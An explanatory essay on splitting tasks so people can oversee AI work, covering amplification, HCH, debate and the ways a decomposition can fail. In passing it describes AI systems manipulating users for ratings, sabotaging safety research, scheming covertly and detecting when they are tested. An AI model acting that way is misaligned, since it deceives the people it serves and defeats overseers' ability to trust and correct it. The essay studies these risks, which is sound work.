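# Trust in choosing how a task is split for human oversight

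## How does splitting a task let people oversee work they cannot judge whole?

Task decomposition is a way of supervising work that is too large or too specialised for one person to judge. Someone divides the work into smaller questions, people or machines answer them, and someone combines the answers into a verdict on the whole. Large organisations have always run more or less like this. Since about 2018, AI safety researchers have also proposed using it to supervise AI systems that know more than the people supervising them.

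The need to split tasks arises from how engineers train AI systems, which improve by following a signal of how well they are doing. In Go, the rules provide that signal, and for a job like labelling photographs, people can provide it. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) consider tasks where neither works, such as making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. They call these tasks "beyond human scale" because a single person can neither perform them nor take in enough of the situation to tell whether an AI agent is performing them well. Results do come in eventually, but for a city's transit system they estimate a ten-year delay for each new data point. Quicker measures can cause other problems, since a system rewarded for users' reported satisfaction may learn to manipulate users into giving high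 ratings.

Sometimes people cannot judge a whole task because they lack the knowledge. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an essay in the journal Distill, gives the example of deciding whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice, which takes both medicine and law, and adds that some questions may need more fields of expertise than any one person has. Other tasks, such as chess, can require too much computation. Capable systems can also give answers that sound plausible but are wrong in ways that are hard to notice, so a person's approval of such an answer mostly reflects how it reads.

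Splitting a task reduces how much a person has to judge at once. CeSIA's *Task Decomposition*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, gives the example of summarizing a book. Few people can judge a summary of a long book without reading the book, but most can check a summary of a few pages against those pages. So a fixed rule cuts the book into chunks, people judge summaries of the chunks, and a model learns from their judgments. The process then repeats on the summaries until one summary covers the book.

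When subquestions have subquestions of their own, the result is a decomposition tree. Christiano and his co-authors gave one for choosing between two designs for a public transit system. Cut down to a few branches, it looks like this:

```
Which of the two transit designs is better?
├── Which is more useful?
│   ├── Which riders does each design serve well or badly?
│   ├── How many people will use each, and can it carry them?
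│   └── How common will delays be?
├── Which costs less in total?
│   ├── What will construction cost?
│   └── What will maintenance cost over the years?
└── What could go wrong with each?
```

The question at the top of the tree is the one somebody needs answered. The branches directly under a question form a split, which is a set of subquestions chosen to stand in for that question and a rule, often unstated, for combining their answers. The questions at the bottom, called leaves, should be small enough for a person to judge directly. The leaves in this tree are not yet small enough. For example, forecasting how many people will use a design would itself divide into measuring current ridership, correcting the counts for errors and extrapolating the trend.

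### Amplification, HCH and debate

Christiano and his co-authors proposed iterated amplification, which uses such trees to train a model. A person, H, is given a question and asks a subquestion that would help answer it. The current model, X, answers the subquestion. H asks another, and after a fixed number of rounds H answers the original question. Engineers then train X to predict what this team of one person and several copies of X would answer, put the improved X back into the team, and repeat. At the start X answers at random, so the team is no better than H alone. As X learns to give H's answers to simple questions, H can answer slightly harder ones by breaking them into simple ones, and X then learns those answers too. To save human time, a separate model learns to imitate how H asks subquestions and combines the answers. If all goes well, the final X can answer without a tree, and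 its answers approximate those of an exponentially large team of copies of H.

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is Christiano's name for the ideal that remains when the machine learning is removed and the tree can grow without limit. A person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult copies of their own, and so on down. Nobody could build it, but *Factored Cognition*, from Ought, a research organisation that studied whether thinking divides into small independent tasks, illustrates it with an example. You have fifteen minutes and a computer, and you can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who also have fifteen minutes each but whose answers reach you instantly. If every copy has 100 copies of its own, there are 10,000 assistants two levels down, none of whom has thought for more than fifteen minutes. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI,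 told Daniel Filan on his podcast AXRP that HCH is one model of a good answer, namely the answer a person would give with more thought and more resources. The hope that its answers would be trustworthy rests on the whole tree being made up of people trying to answer well.

Debate uses the same kind of tree but examines much less of it. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements until a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. In their example, Alice and Bob debate where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow one line of argument to a point the judge can settle,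 without listing everything that matters about Alaska and Bali. Because each debater would have taken a better line if there had been one, the outcome of this line is evidence about all the others. It is good evidence only if lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie, as Irving and colleagues claim.

Their experiment was small. A program acting as judge saw six pixels of a handwritten digit and named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were picked at random. When an honest program and a lying one took turns picking them, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images. The figures are not quite comparable, since the judge chose among ten digits in the first test and between two in the second, and no person acted as judge. Researchers are still building on the proposal. Buhl (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, used it to outline a safety case, an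 argument that a particular system will not cause egregious harm. The system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. The argument relies partly on the claim that an agent good at debate will be mostly honest.

### Four jobs

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) treats these schemes as closely related, which makes sense because each reduces the hard problem to pieces that a person can manage or verify. But somebody has to do other work before and after a person judges those pieces, as an invented example can illustrate.

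Suppose a hospital committee must decide whether a drug trial shows that the drug works. The trial report runs to hundreds of pages, and nobody on the committee is a statistician. Someone splits the question into four:

- Was the allocation of patients to the drug or the placebo random?
- Is the arithmetic right?
- Is the effect statistically significant, meaning that a difference this large would be unlikely if the drug did nothing?
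- Did the investigators record side effects?

If all four answers are yes, the committee will conclude that the trial shows the drug works.

Whoever wrote that list of four questions is the splitter, whose job was to choose the subquestions. For the sufficiency check, someone reads the list rather than the trial and judges whether correct answers to the four questions would settle what the committee set out to decide. Answering the leaves, or subquestions, means opening the report, finding how the investigators assigned patients and adding up the columns. The last step is recombination, and here the overall answer is yes if all four answers are yes.

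The schemes hand these jobs to different parties.

| Job | Iterated amplification | HCH | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the subquestions | The person, or a model that imitates them | The person at each point of the tree | The debaters |
| Checking that they suffice | No separate step; the person uses their own judgment | No separate step | The opposing debater can object, and the judge decides |
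| Answering the leaves | The person at first, later the model | The people at the bottom of the tree | The judge |
| Recombining the answers | The person, or a model that imitates them | The person at each point of the tree | The judge, under the rules of the game |

The sufficiency check is the easiest of the four to overlook. When Irving and colleagues broke amplification into modules, they listed a Questioner that produces subquestions, an Answerer that answers them, and a Checker. Despite its name, the Checker takes the question, the subquestions and their answers, and returns a recombined answer to the original question. In the toy version that Christiano and colleagues programmed, the stand-in for the person returned a question mark when the answers to the subquestions were inconsistent or inconclusive. This guards against bad answers, but it would not detect a missing subquestion.

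### Trust in small judgments only

Defenders of these schemes say that nobody has to supervise a system cleverer than themselves, because people need to be trusted only on small, easy judgments, which they are good at. CeSIA argues that simpler tasks are easier to verify and make it easier for people to give a model useful feedback. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, describe the aim of debate as breaking the problem down into "a manageable subtask". *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* argues that a strong enough judge in a debate could test complex reasoning that they would never have produced themselves, by asking whether it is consistent with itself and with facts that they can check.

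Irving and colleagues give a clear example using prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below a million, and the judge cannot count them. Alice must also say how many there are below half a million, which commits her to a count for each half of the range. If her total is false, the count for at least one half is also false, and her opponent, Bob, says which. She divides that half again, and after about twenty rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. The judge can therefore decide a claim about a million numbers by doing some adding and subtracting and checking whether one number is prime.

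Irving and colleagues thought that something similar might work even when the judge does not know what the words mean. Someone who has never heard of a "left adjoint" can still see that if A is the left adjoint of B, there is only one B, and nothing has more than one left adjoint, then there is only one A. Irving and colleagues expected this idea to make readers uneasy, and they left it to experiments to test whether people judge such steps reliably. So there is some doubt even about the smallest steps, but splitting them further can reduce it, which is why the reply is a serious one.

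Splitting a task into small questions directly helps people with one job, answering the smallest questions, or leaves. The prime-counting debate needs no further judgment, because the two halves of a range make up the whole range and adding their counts gives the total. The same is true of the toy tasks in Christiano's experiments. For example, you can find where an item ends up after 2*k* rounds of the same shuffle by asking where it is after *k* rounds, then where an item starting from that position would be after *k* more. Algebra guarantees that two correct answers give a correct result. A committee with a trial report has no such guarantee. Even if every leaf is small, the splitter may have asked the wrong questions, asked too few, or chosen the wrong rule for combining the answers.

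The defenders have separate arguments about those jobs. On choosing the subquestions, Christiano and colleagues argued that splitting a task is "strictly easier" than solving it without the model's help. Their experiments offer limited support for this. On five algorithmic tasks, amplification learned almost as fast as a model trained directly on correct answers, and it needed only tens of thousands of examples of splitting, whereas direct training took tens of millions of examples. But a hand-written program did the splitting, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments don't show whether people can split interesting real-world tasks. Finding a good split and recognising one may also differ in difficulty. Christiano and colleagues also pointed out that a split need not be good to be useful in training, since the team only has to do somewhat better than the model alone.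 That is a reason to expect the model to improve, but a committee deciding whether to approve a drug needs a stronger reason to trust the split.

Amplification assumes, as Irving and colleagues spell out, that a person who cannot answer a question can still divide it into subquestions whose answers would let them reconstruct the answer. This one assumption covers choosing the subquestions, their sufficiency and combining the answers. Debate asks less of the person, because each debater has a motive to point out whatever the other left out. Irving and colleagues saw it as an apparent advantage that debate could work even where no human could find strong enough subquestions. More then depends on the debaters, and an honest one may face an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument known to be wrong somewhere but in which neither side can find the faulty step.

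Recombining the parts gets the least attention. For the transit designs, Christiano and colleagues accepted that someone must make value judgments about how to weigh benefits against risks, and hoped the model would learn those judgments along with everything else. Irving and colleagues thought a debate could perfectly settle a summary of many pieces of evidence when a simple operation like addition combines them, but were unsure about other cases.

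The committee's rule that four yeses make a yes looks as simple as addition, but it is not addition. A careful layperson with a little help on the statistics could answer the drug-trial subquestions by looking up how the investigators assigned the patients, redoing the sums, comparing the reported significance level with the usual threshold and finding the table of side effects. Suppose all four answers are yes, and all four are correct.

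## How can every part be answered correctly and the whole still be wrong?

The committee can correctly answer all four questions, about the allocation of patients, the arithmetic, the significance level and the side effects, and still approve a drug that does nothing. The fault then lies in the choice of questions or in the rule that four yeses mean approval. Fact-checking with language models has the same problem. According to *Reasoning-CV* (2025), a paper on training models to verify claims, splitting a claim wrongly can lead to the wrong verdict even when the checker judges every piece correctly.

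### What makes a split sound

A split is sound if correct answers to its subquestions always give the correct answer to the whole. An unsound split can still lead to the correct answer by luck. If the drug does work, the committee's four questions will lead to the right verdict even though the answers don't establish it.

If the whole is judged true when every part is true and false otherwise, a sound split must meet two conditions. Four yeses must guarantee that the drug works, and a single no must guarantee that it doesn't. The committee's list meets neither condition. For example, a drug can work even if the investigators forgot to record side effects. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which describes a way to estimate how far to trust an AI agent's work, requires both conditions by asking for subclaims that are "individually necessary and jointly sufficient". For a software repair,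 the two subclaims might be that the agent has fixed the reported bug and that it has introduced no new defects. A language model writes these splits, though, and it may not meet the requirement.

Engineers who certify safety-critical systems have dealt with this problem for longer. They write assurance cases, which are trees of claims about a system with evidence at the leaves. In *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, Murphy et al. (2025) say the top claim follows if every piece of evidence is adequate for the claim it supports and every step from subclaims to claim is sound. Checking the leaves tests only the first condition. The second is easy to meet in one of their examples, where one can show that event *a* always precedes event *b* by showing that *a* precedes *c* and *c* precedes *b*. This works for any three events, just as counting primes in two halves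 works for any range.

Most claims about the world have no such logic behind them. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) distinguish steps where the subclaims entail the parent claim from steps where they only suggest it, and recommend the first kind wherever possible. Suppose the claim is that a software test was sound, and the subclaims are that the test procedure was sound, that the engineers tested the actual software, and that the "oracle" used to judge whether each test result is right was sound. These don't entail the claim, because something else could have spoiled the test. So Bloomfield and Rushby add a "side claim" that nothing else could have, and require evidence for it. This makes the sufficiency check part of the tree. Early in a project, when nobody can support the side claim yet, they suggest a placeholder that reads "something missing here", so that the gap stays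 visible.

The side claim is rarely a small judgment. To show that only three things can spoil a test, for example, someone needs a theory of testing. The drug committee had no theory of what can spoil a trial. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend developing such theories separately so that experts can review and reuse them.

### Parts that do not join up

Suppose a fact-checker must decide whether the mayor opened the new bridge in 2019. One article reports that the mayor opened a bridge, and another reports that a bridge opened in 2019. Each part of the claim has support, but the articles are about different bridges. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) call this "patchwork aggregation". They studied systems that divide a claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, search documents for text that supports each part, and accept the claim if they find support for every part.

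The committee's question about significance has a similar gap, because a significant difference can still be tiny. In a trial with enough patients, a drug that lowers blood pressure by a barely measurable amount can pass the significance test, but nobody on the committee would say that such a drug works. The committee can therefore have four correct answers and still not know whether the drug works.

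A reviewer can find this problem fairly easily by setting the four answers next to the original question and trying to imagine a case where all four are yes and the drug is still useless. This takes some thought but doesn't require opening the trial report. Checking the answers again wouldn't reveal the problem, because they are all correct.

### The question nobody asked

Before a trial begins, investigators usually declare in a public registry which outcomes they will measure and which one is primary. Suppose the investigators in the committee's trial registered survival after one year, found no difference, and then reported days spent in hospital, where they did find one. The allocation was still random, the sums are right, the difference in hospital days is significant and the table of side effects is there. But the list leaves out the deciding question, which is whether the reported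 outcome is the one registered beforehand.

A significance test accounts for luck only if someone chose the outcome in advance. With the usual threshold, a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing on any one outcome. If the investigators measure twenty unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. In that case, the answer to the committee's third question is arithmetically correct but provides very little evidence that the drug works.

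This kind of switching is common in published trials. The *COMPare* project checked the reports of 67 trials, published in five leading medical journals between October 2015 and January 2016, against what the investigators had declared in advance. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* reports that they left out 354 outcomes the investigators had specified and silently added 357 they had not. Those counts include minor outcomes. For primary outcomes alone, *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* cites a pooled analysis of 27 earlier studies in which the median rate of discrepancy was 31%. Some switches have good reasons, especially when doctors are still learning about a new disease. But of 104 COVID-19 trials that switched outcomes, only 16 justified it in their reports, according to *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized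 controlled trials*.

Comparing the four questions with the whole would help here only if someone on the committee already knew that trials can go wrong in this way. The trial report wouldn't show them the problem either, because the evidence is in the registry. AI models can also leave out a question when they choose how to split a task.

### Answers to a neighbouring question

A list of subquestions can also be complete and logically tight for a slightly different question from the one asked. If the committee wants to know whether patients will live longer and the trial measured blood pressure, even a perfect set of subquestions about the trial will leave the committee's question unanswered. The change can be small enough to miss. In 21 of the 104 COVID-19 trials that switched outcomes, the outcome kept its name while the time frame or the way of measuring it changed.

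Bloomfield and Rushby work through a case of this with the test oracle. The evidence for the oracle is that engineers validated it extensively against the previous version of the system. This looks strong until a critic asks whether the requirements have changed since then. If they have, good results on the old version are about as likely whether or not the oracle is sound for the new requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby use a measure of evidential weight that captures this, where *e* is the evidence and *c* is the claim:

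(P(*e* given *c*) − P(*e* given not-*c*)) / (P(*e* given *c*) + P(*e* given not-*c*))

If the evidence appears 90% of the time when the claim is true and 10% of the time when it is false, the measure is 0.8. If it appears 90% of the time either way, the measure is zero, however impressive the evidence looks. The engineers correctly answered whether the oracle was sound for the old system, but someone used their answer for the new one.

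This kind of drift seems to be rare and mild when a split only breaks up text that is already on the page. *VetScore* (2026) is a system that checks answers to veterinary questions claim by claim. Its developers inspected 120 randomly chosen passages that a model had split and found problems in 11, including 5 where the split had slightly changed the meaning. When they corrected the faulty splits by hand and scored them again, the scores moved by 0.07 on average. That is mildly reassuring, but restating a sentence as several shorter ones is about the easiest kind of splitting. Splitting a question in a drug trial is harder because the splitter has to work out what the question depends on.

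Someone who compares a subquestion with the original question can often spot drift between them without seeing the rest of the list. This is harder when the original question can't be measured directly. Nobody can safely test whether an advanced AI system would cause serious harm by letting it try, so researchers measure stand-ins, such as its scores on honesty tests. It is then difficult to judge how well a stand-in reflects the real question.

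### True statements in a misleading order

Mike is violent towards Amy, Amy leaves him, and later she goes out with John. If the story is reordered so that Amy goes out with John, Mike is violent, and Amy leaves him, each statement is still true, but her going out with John looks like the cause of his violence. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, give a story like this as an example of a lie made entirely of true statements. They built a test, MontageLie, to see whether automatic checkers can catch such lies.

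Zheng and colleagues started with 1,303 true summaries of book passages and television episodes, each paired with its source text. A language model, GPT-4o mini, broke each summary into events in chronological order. A program shuffled the events by a controlled amount, and the model then wrote a fluent new summary that presented them as if they had happened in the shuffled order. The researchers measured the shuffling as the share of all pairs of events that were in the wrong order. Five events make ten pairs, so swapping two neighbours gives 0.1, which falls in their hardest range of 0.05 to 0.15. False summaries in the easiest range, 0.8 to 0.9, tell the true story almost backwards. Two people read 200 of the false summaries and judged that nearly all had changed the meaning while leaving the events intact.

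Each checker scored every summary on how well it matched its source. The table shows how well those scores separated true summaries from lies, averaged over four levels of difficulty. A value of 100 means perfect separation, and 50 is what guessing would achieve.

| Checker | How it reads the summary | Score |
|---|---|---|
| FactScore, using GPT-4o mini | One fact at a time | 50.5 |
| SummaC, weaker version | One sentence at a time | 51.6 |
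| SummaC, stronger version | One sentence at a time | 55.9 |
| AlignScore | One sentence at a time | 56.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | Whole | 64.2 |
| DoveScore, using GPT-4o mini | One fact at a time, plus the order of events | 65.3 |

The same model did much worse when it checked facts separately than when it read the whole summary, and a better model would not change that. Every fact in both the true summary and the lie is correct, so even a perfect checker of single facts would give both full marks and score 50. Models also scored poorly when they read whole summaries, but those models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones would probably do better. A model wrote the lies, so they may differ from those that people tell.

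To address this, Zheng and colleagues designed DoveScore, which checks each fact and then compares the order of events in the summary with their order in the source, in effect adding the missing subquestion. DoveScore scored almost 15 points higher than FactScore, but only about one point higher than the same model reading the whole summary. On the hardest lies, it did slightly worse than the best model that read whole summaries.

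A summary can mislead through its choice of facts as well as their order, and a question about order would not catch a misleading choice. For example, a summary could describe only the hospitals where the drug did well, and every sentence would pass a check. Debaters can also mislead with true statements, which is why one debate rule forbids misleading implications.

### Reports that share an assumption

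In the cases so far, someone could in principle repair the split by adding or rewording a question. It is harder to see what to add when the parts are all relevant and correct but depend on one another. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, examines this problem in a plan to have AI agents do the research that shows the next generation of agents is safe.

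Under the plan, human and AI researchers produce many papers, and someone combines them into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research aren't sabotaging it, but argue that the assessment could still be badly wrong even if every paper is correct up to its stated uncertainty.

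The argument is that no single paper settles the question, and the doubts each one leaves are connected. The papers share methods and assumptions, the agents that wrote them share training data and internal weights, and the people who reviewed them share biases. Anyone combining the papers has to estimate how strong these connections are. Some are easy to see, as when two papers use the same technique. Others are unknown, and a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them do. Anyone who treats the papers as independent will be too confident. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all point to safety and all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. If the theory is wrong, the evidence from all ten is in doubt.

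The effect can be large, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and a report on it comes out positive with probability 0.8 if it is safe and 0.4 if it is unsafe. Each positive report doubles the odds that the system is safe. After ten positive reports, the odds are 1,024 to 1, and the chance that it is unsafe is about 0.1%.

Now suppose that all ten reports assume the system can't tell when someone is testing it, and that there is a 10% chance this is false. If it is false, a report comes out positive 80% of the time whether the system is safe or not. A safe system still gets ten positives with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%. An unsafe one gets them with probability 0.9 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 1.1%, nearly all of it from the case where the assumption is false. After ten positives, the chance that the system is unsafe is 1.1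 / (10.7 + 1.1), or about 9%.

| Positive reports | Chance unsafe if the reports are independent | Chance unsafe with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 5 | 3% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 9.1% |

The first row shows why examining the reports one at a time would not help. For a single report, the assumption changes the answer by about two percentage points, so a careful reviewer might reasonably list it as a minor limitation. If ten reviewers each did this, the combined estimate would be wrong by a factor of more than ninety. More reports of the same kind wouldn't help either, because the chance that the system is unsafe never falls below one in eleven. But if testing the assumption reduced its chance of being false from 10% to 1%, ten positive reports would leave about a 1% chance that the system is unsafe.

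Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument but no measurements. How much the problem matters depends on how many papers an assessment needs. It would be absent from an assessment based on one decisive experiment and severe in one based on a large body of weak evidence. Bowkis and colleagues consider having an AI agent pick out a few key papers. That would leave fewer papers to combine, but people would have to trust the agent's judgment about which ones matter, which is a judgment about how to split the question. They also point to Bayesian belief networks, a safety engineering method for mapping which uncertainties depend on which. The method can handle connections that someone has noticed. They conclude that existing oversight schemes, including debate and amplification, don't yet deal adequately with connected uncertainties.

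### When the majority on the parts contradicts the majority on the whole

Panels often answer subquestions by voting, which can cause trouble even when the split is sound. List and Pettit discuss a court of three judges in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002). A defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. The judges vote as follows.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
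|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority's three answers contradict one another, a problem called the doctrinal paradox. The defendant is liable if the court votes on the two parts and then applies the law, but not if it votes directly on liability.

List and Pettit give a more striking case, in which workers decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They should do so if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss is bearable. Each of three workers rejects a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice, yet each condition is accepted by two votes to one. A panel that voted separately on each part of an AI system's review could approve the system even though every reviewer would reject it.

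Neither procedure is always more reliable. The law makes the defendant liable exactly when there was a contract and a breach, so if the majorities are right about both, the direct vote against liability is wrong. But suppose each judge is right about each part only 70% of the time, independently. If the defendant is liable, voting on the parts gives the right verdict 61% of the time and voting on liability gives it 49% of the time. If there was a contract but no breach, the figures are 83% and 89% respectively.

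A cleverer voting rule can't remove the conflict entirely. List and Pettit proved that no rule meets all of these conditions:

- It works for any combination of consistent individual opinions.
- It treats all members alike.
- It decides each question only by the votes on that question, in the same way for every question.
- It always produces a complete and consistent set of group judgments.

Groups therefore have to give something up. They can require a large majority, but with three questions, consistency requires more than two thirds, and the court above would then decide nothing. They can instead vote only on the premises and derive the rest, but then whoever picks the premises chooses how the task is split. List and Pettit point out that nothing marks some propositions as premises, and people can reasonably disagree about which ones to treat that way.

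*Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (Dietrich, 2016) shows what someone who chooses the questions can do. In its example, the chair of a central bank's board wants the board to conclude that prices will rise, but knows most members think they won't. So he replaces that question with two others, whether the economy will grow and whether growth would mean rising prices.

| Question | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Majority |
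|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will prices rise? | yes | no | no | no |
| Will the economy grow? | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Would growth mean rising prices? | yes | yes | no | yes |

The two new answers together imply that prices will rise. The chair hasn't lied, miscounted or changed anyone's mind.

Dietrich asked whether any way of combining votes would stop this. To prevent the chair from reversing any verdict, even one the board only implies, the rule for any agenda with more than one issue must either follow one fixed member or always return the same result. Milder requirements allow other rules on some agendas. Dietrich assumes that the chair's choice of questions doesn't change members' opinions, and he studies opportunities for manipulation without claiming that chairs take them. The chair might also be right that prices will rise.

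A board can easily hold a direct vote on the original question, which would reveal the conflict that a recount of each vote would miss. A direct vote is less useful to an overseer, because people split a task when they don't trust their own judgment of the whole.

### Putting the whole back in view

Most of these failures, then, are visible only to someone who compares the parts with the whole, and Dey and Collomosse measured how much accuracy such a comparison can recover. They had small language models judge 1,000 factual claims, each usually settled by a single passage of evidence. In one method, the models judged each claim whole. In another, they judged its parts, such as who, what and when, separately. In the third, they judged the parts, then checked whether the evidence supported the full claim and revised the verdict if it didn't. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

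| Model | Whole claim | Parts only | Parts, then whole claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 88.2 | 64.6 | 84.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 81.7 | 69.0 | 74.7 |
| Gemma2-9B | 88.7 | 61.1 | 78.7 |

Judging the parts alone lowered accuracy by 13 to 28 points, and the comparison recovered a good share of that. On the other sets of claims tested, splitting usually lowered accuracy by less, and once or twice it helped. Over all the combinations of model and data where splitting hurt, the comparison recovered 53% of the lost accuracy. Dey and Collomosse blame the rigid list of questions more than splitting itself, and in their tests splitting often made it more likely that the text cited for a verdict supported the claim.

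Comparing the parts with the whole can catch parts that don't fit together or have drifted from the claim. But Dey and Collomosse do not expect it to catch a passage that supports the claim only because it leaves something out, and their later checks can't restore a detail that the system never extracted.

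## Is choosing a good split harder than answering its parts?

Comparing a split with the whole question only helps if someone has proposed a good split. Finding a good split can be much harder than recognising one, as the history of one large number shows.

The seventeenth-century scholar Marin Mersenne claimed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 was prime. According to PrimePages' *193707721*, an entry in an online reference on prime numbers, Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that it was not, but did not find its factors. The factors of this 21-digit number remained unknown for another 27 years.

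Cole (1903), in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*, describes how he found them. He first searched the numbers up to sixteen million and got nowhere. The smaller factor turned out to be about twelve times larger than that. He then looked for a way to write the number as a difference of two squares, because *a*² − *b*² always equals (*a* − *b*)(*a* + *b*). Facts about remainders let him discard nearly all the candidates for *a*, and he ended up with 381,015,982,504² − 380,822,274,783². This gives

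2⁶⁷ − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

The Mathematical Association of America repeats a story in which Cole says the search for the factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1 took him "three years of Sundays". In the same story, he presents the result to a meeting in silence. He works out 2⁶⁷ − 1 on the board, then multiplies the two factors to show that the numbers agree.

The audience could check Cole's factors without trusting him or knowing how he found them. Multiplying a 9-digit number by a 12-digit one takes 108 single-digit multiplications and some adding, the kind of small, easy work that defenders of task decomposition want to leave to people. But how hard the factors are to find depends on who is searching. A laptop can now factor Cole's number in well under a second, while some much larger numbers are still too hard to factor.

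### The decomposition oracle

Rafael Harth argues that HCH and debate differ in this way. He imagines an ideal debate in which a debater answers a question and lists statements that support the answer. The last statement is always that the others together imply the answer, so the opponent can attack the split's sufficiency like any other claim. The opponent picks one statement, the debater supports it with a new list, and they repeat this until the debater stops. The debater wins only if the judge can then verify the last statement the opponent picked, and being 80% sure is not enough.

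Both debaters in this ideal are as capable as possible, so the honest debater will find a good split if one exists at every level. But the person in HCH has to find the split without knowing the answer. Harth compares the debater to a professor choosing the clearest way to demonstrate a known result, and the person in HCH to a student trying to work out the result.

A good subquestion for proving that there are infinitely many primes is whether, given any finite list of primes, you can always construct one that isn't on it. You can, by multiplying the listed primes together, adding one, and taking any prime factor of the result. Dividing the result by a prime on the list leaves a remainder of one, so the new prime can't be on the list. For 2, 3 and 5, this gives 31. A school student can follow this, but few people who hadn't seen the proof would think to ask the question.

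Harth also has a toy case, illustrated here with example numbers. Suppose a question has a million possible splits, only one of which leads to subquestions that a person can judge. A person with time to consider a hundred random splits has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the good one. The ideal debater considers all million and always finds it. HCH would match the ideal debate only if everyone in the tree had what Harth calls a decomposition oracle, an imaginary adviser who always supplies the right split. The tree could instead try every split, but Harth rules this out because a trained model could not imitate such a large search.

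His deeper doubt is about how people come to understand a question. Someone thinking alone for a long time asks a question, learns from the answer, and asks a better one, rather than choosing a split once. Someone choosing a present for a friend might start with her hobbies, realise that she would pick better equipment herself, and then ask what she enjoys but knows less about than they do. Cole, too, turned to squares after his first search failed.

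Harth models this by supposing that each answer improves a person's understanding by a fixed fraction *c*, so that after *t* questions it has grown by a factor of (1 + *c*)ᵗ. If someone in HCH has time for 20 questions and each answer adds 10%, their understanding grows by a factor of 6.7. A person working alone might get only a thousandth as much from each question, but after 100,000 questions their understanding would have grown by a factor of about 22,000. The people further down an HCH tree can do a great deal of work, but they send back only a written answer, which leaves out much of what they learned about the problem.

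Harth tentatively concludes that HCH would not be superintelligent, and he is more optimistic about debate. He was 85% confident that Ought would not get people to solve something like the hardest exercise in a textbook if each person had at most half an hour and no prior knowledge of the material. His model explains why a person can be good at answering small questions but bad at choosing them, though it rests on examples and introspection, and he acknowledges that progress on real problems is much less smooth.

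### Wentworth's case from human organisations

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that people are generally bad at splitting intellectual work, and that this is obvious to anyone who has worked in a company of more than a dozen people. He was deliberately arguing one side, and said his considered opinions were usually kinder.

Wentworth thinks organisations struggle because good coordination is scarce, and so are good ways of passing work between people who know different things. Defenders of HCH often say that, unlike a real bureaucracy, it consists of people who are all trying to help, but he replies that most bureaucrats are trying to help too. For example, a business owner knows what she wants from a contract and her lawyer knows the law. Wentworth expects that an owner who was also an expert in contracts would usually write a better one than the two of them together.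 Businesses have had this problem for centuries and would profit from solving it, but they have found no general solution. He also cites an experiment by Ought in which people worked on a programming problem one after another, for a few minutes each, and made little cumulative progress.

Wentworth thinks the problem carries over to HCH because its members are people, or models that imitate people. Suppose someone far down the tree ignores their task and reports that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the report is persuasive, each person above will pass it on, whether or not it is true. A huge tree will produce many such reports, and the most persuasive ones will reach the top even if everyone means well.

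He grants that some work splits well, such as work on production lines and in competitive markets for interchangeable products. He is also more hopeful about mathematics than about anything involving the real world, and he accepts that a hundred people get more done in a month than one person. But using these schemes to make AI safe would mean splitting a great many problems, and a single problem that people can't split without missing something crucial could spoil the result. If a project requires splitting 100 problems, and people have an independent 99% chance of splitting each one well, the whole project has only a 37% chance of going well.

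The contract example is weaker than it looks because it compares a pair of people with a single expert who knows everything relevant, and no such expert exists for tasks beyond human scale. For those tasks, a split that loses something may still be the best option available. The argument about missing something crucial is harder to answer, because an overseer who relies on a split needs it to be right, not just better than nothing.

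### Can the tree work out its own splits?

A natural reply to Harth and Wentworth is that "How should I split this?" is itself a question, so a person who doesn't know can ask for help with it. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* gives an example. Someone estimating how many dimes would fill a bathtub asks for a few ways to approach the task and gets a list of five. They then ask someone to apply each approach, and get five results to compare.

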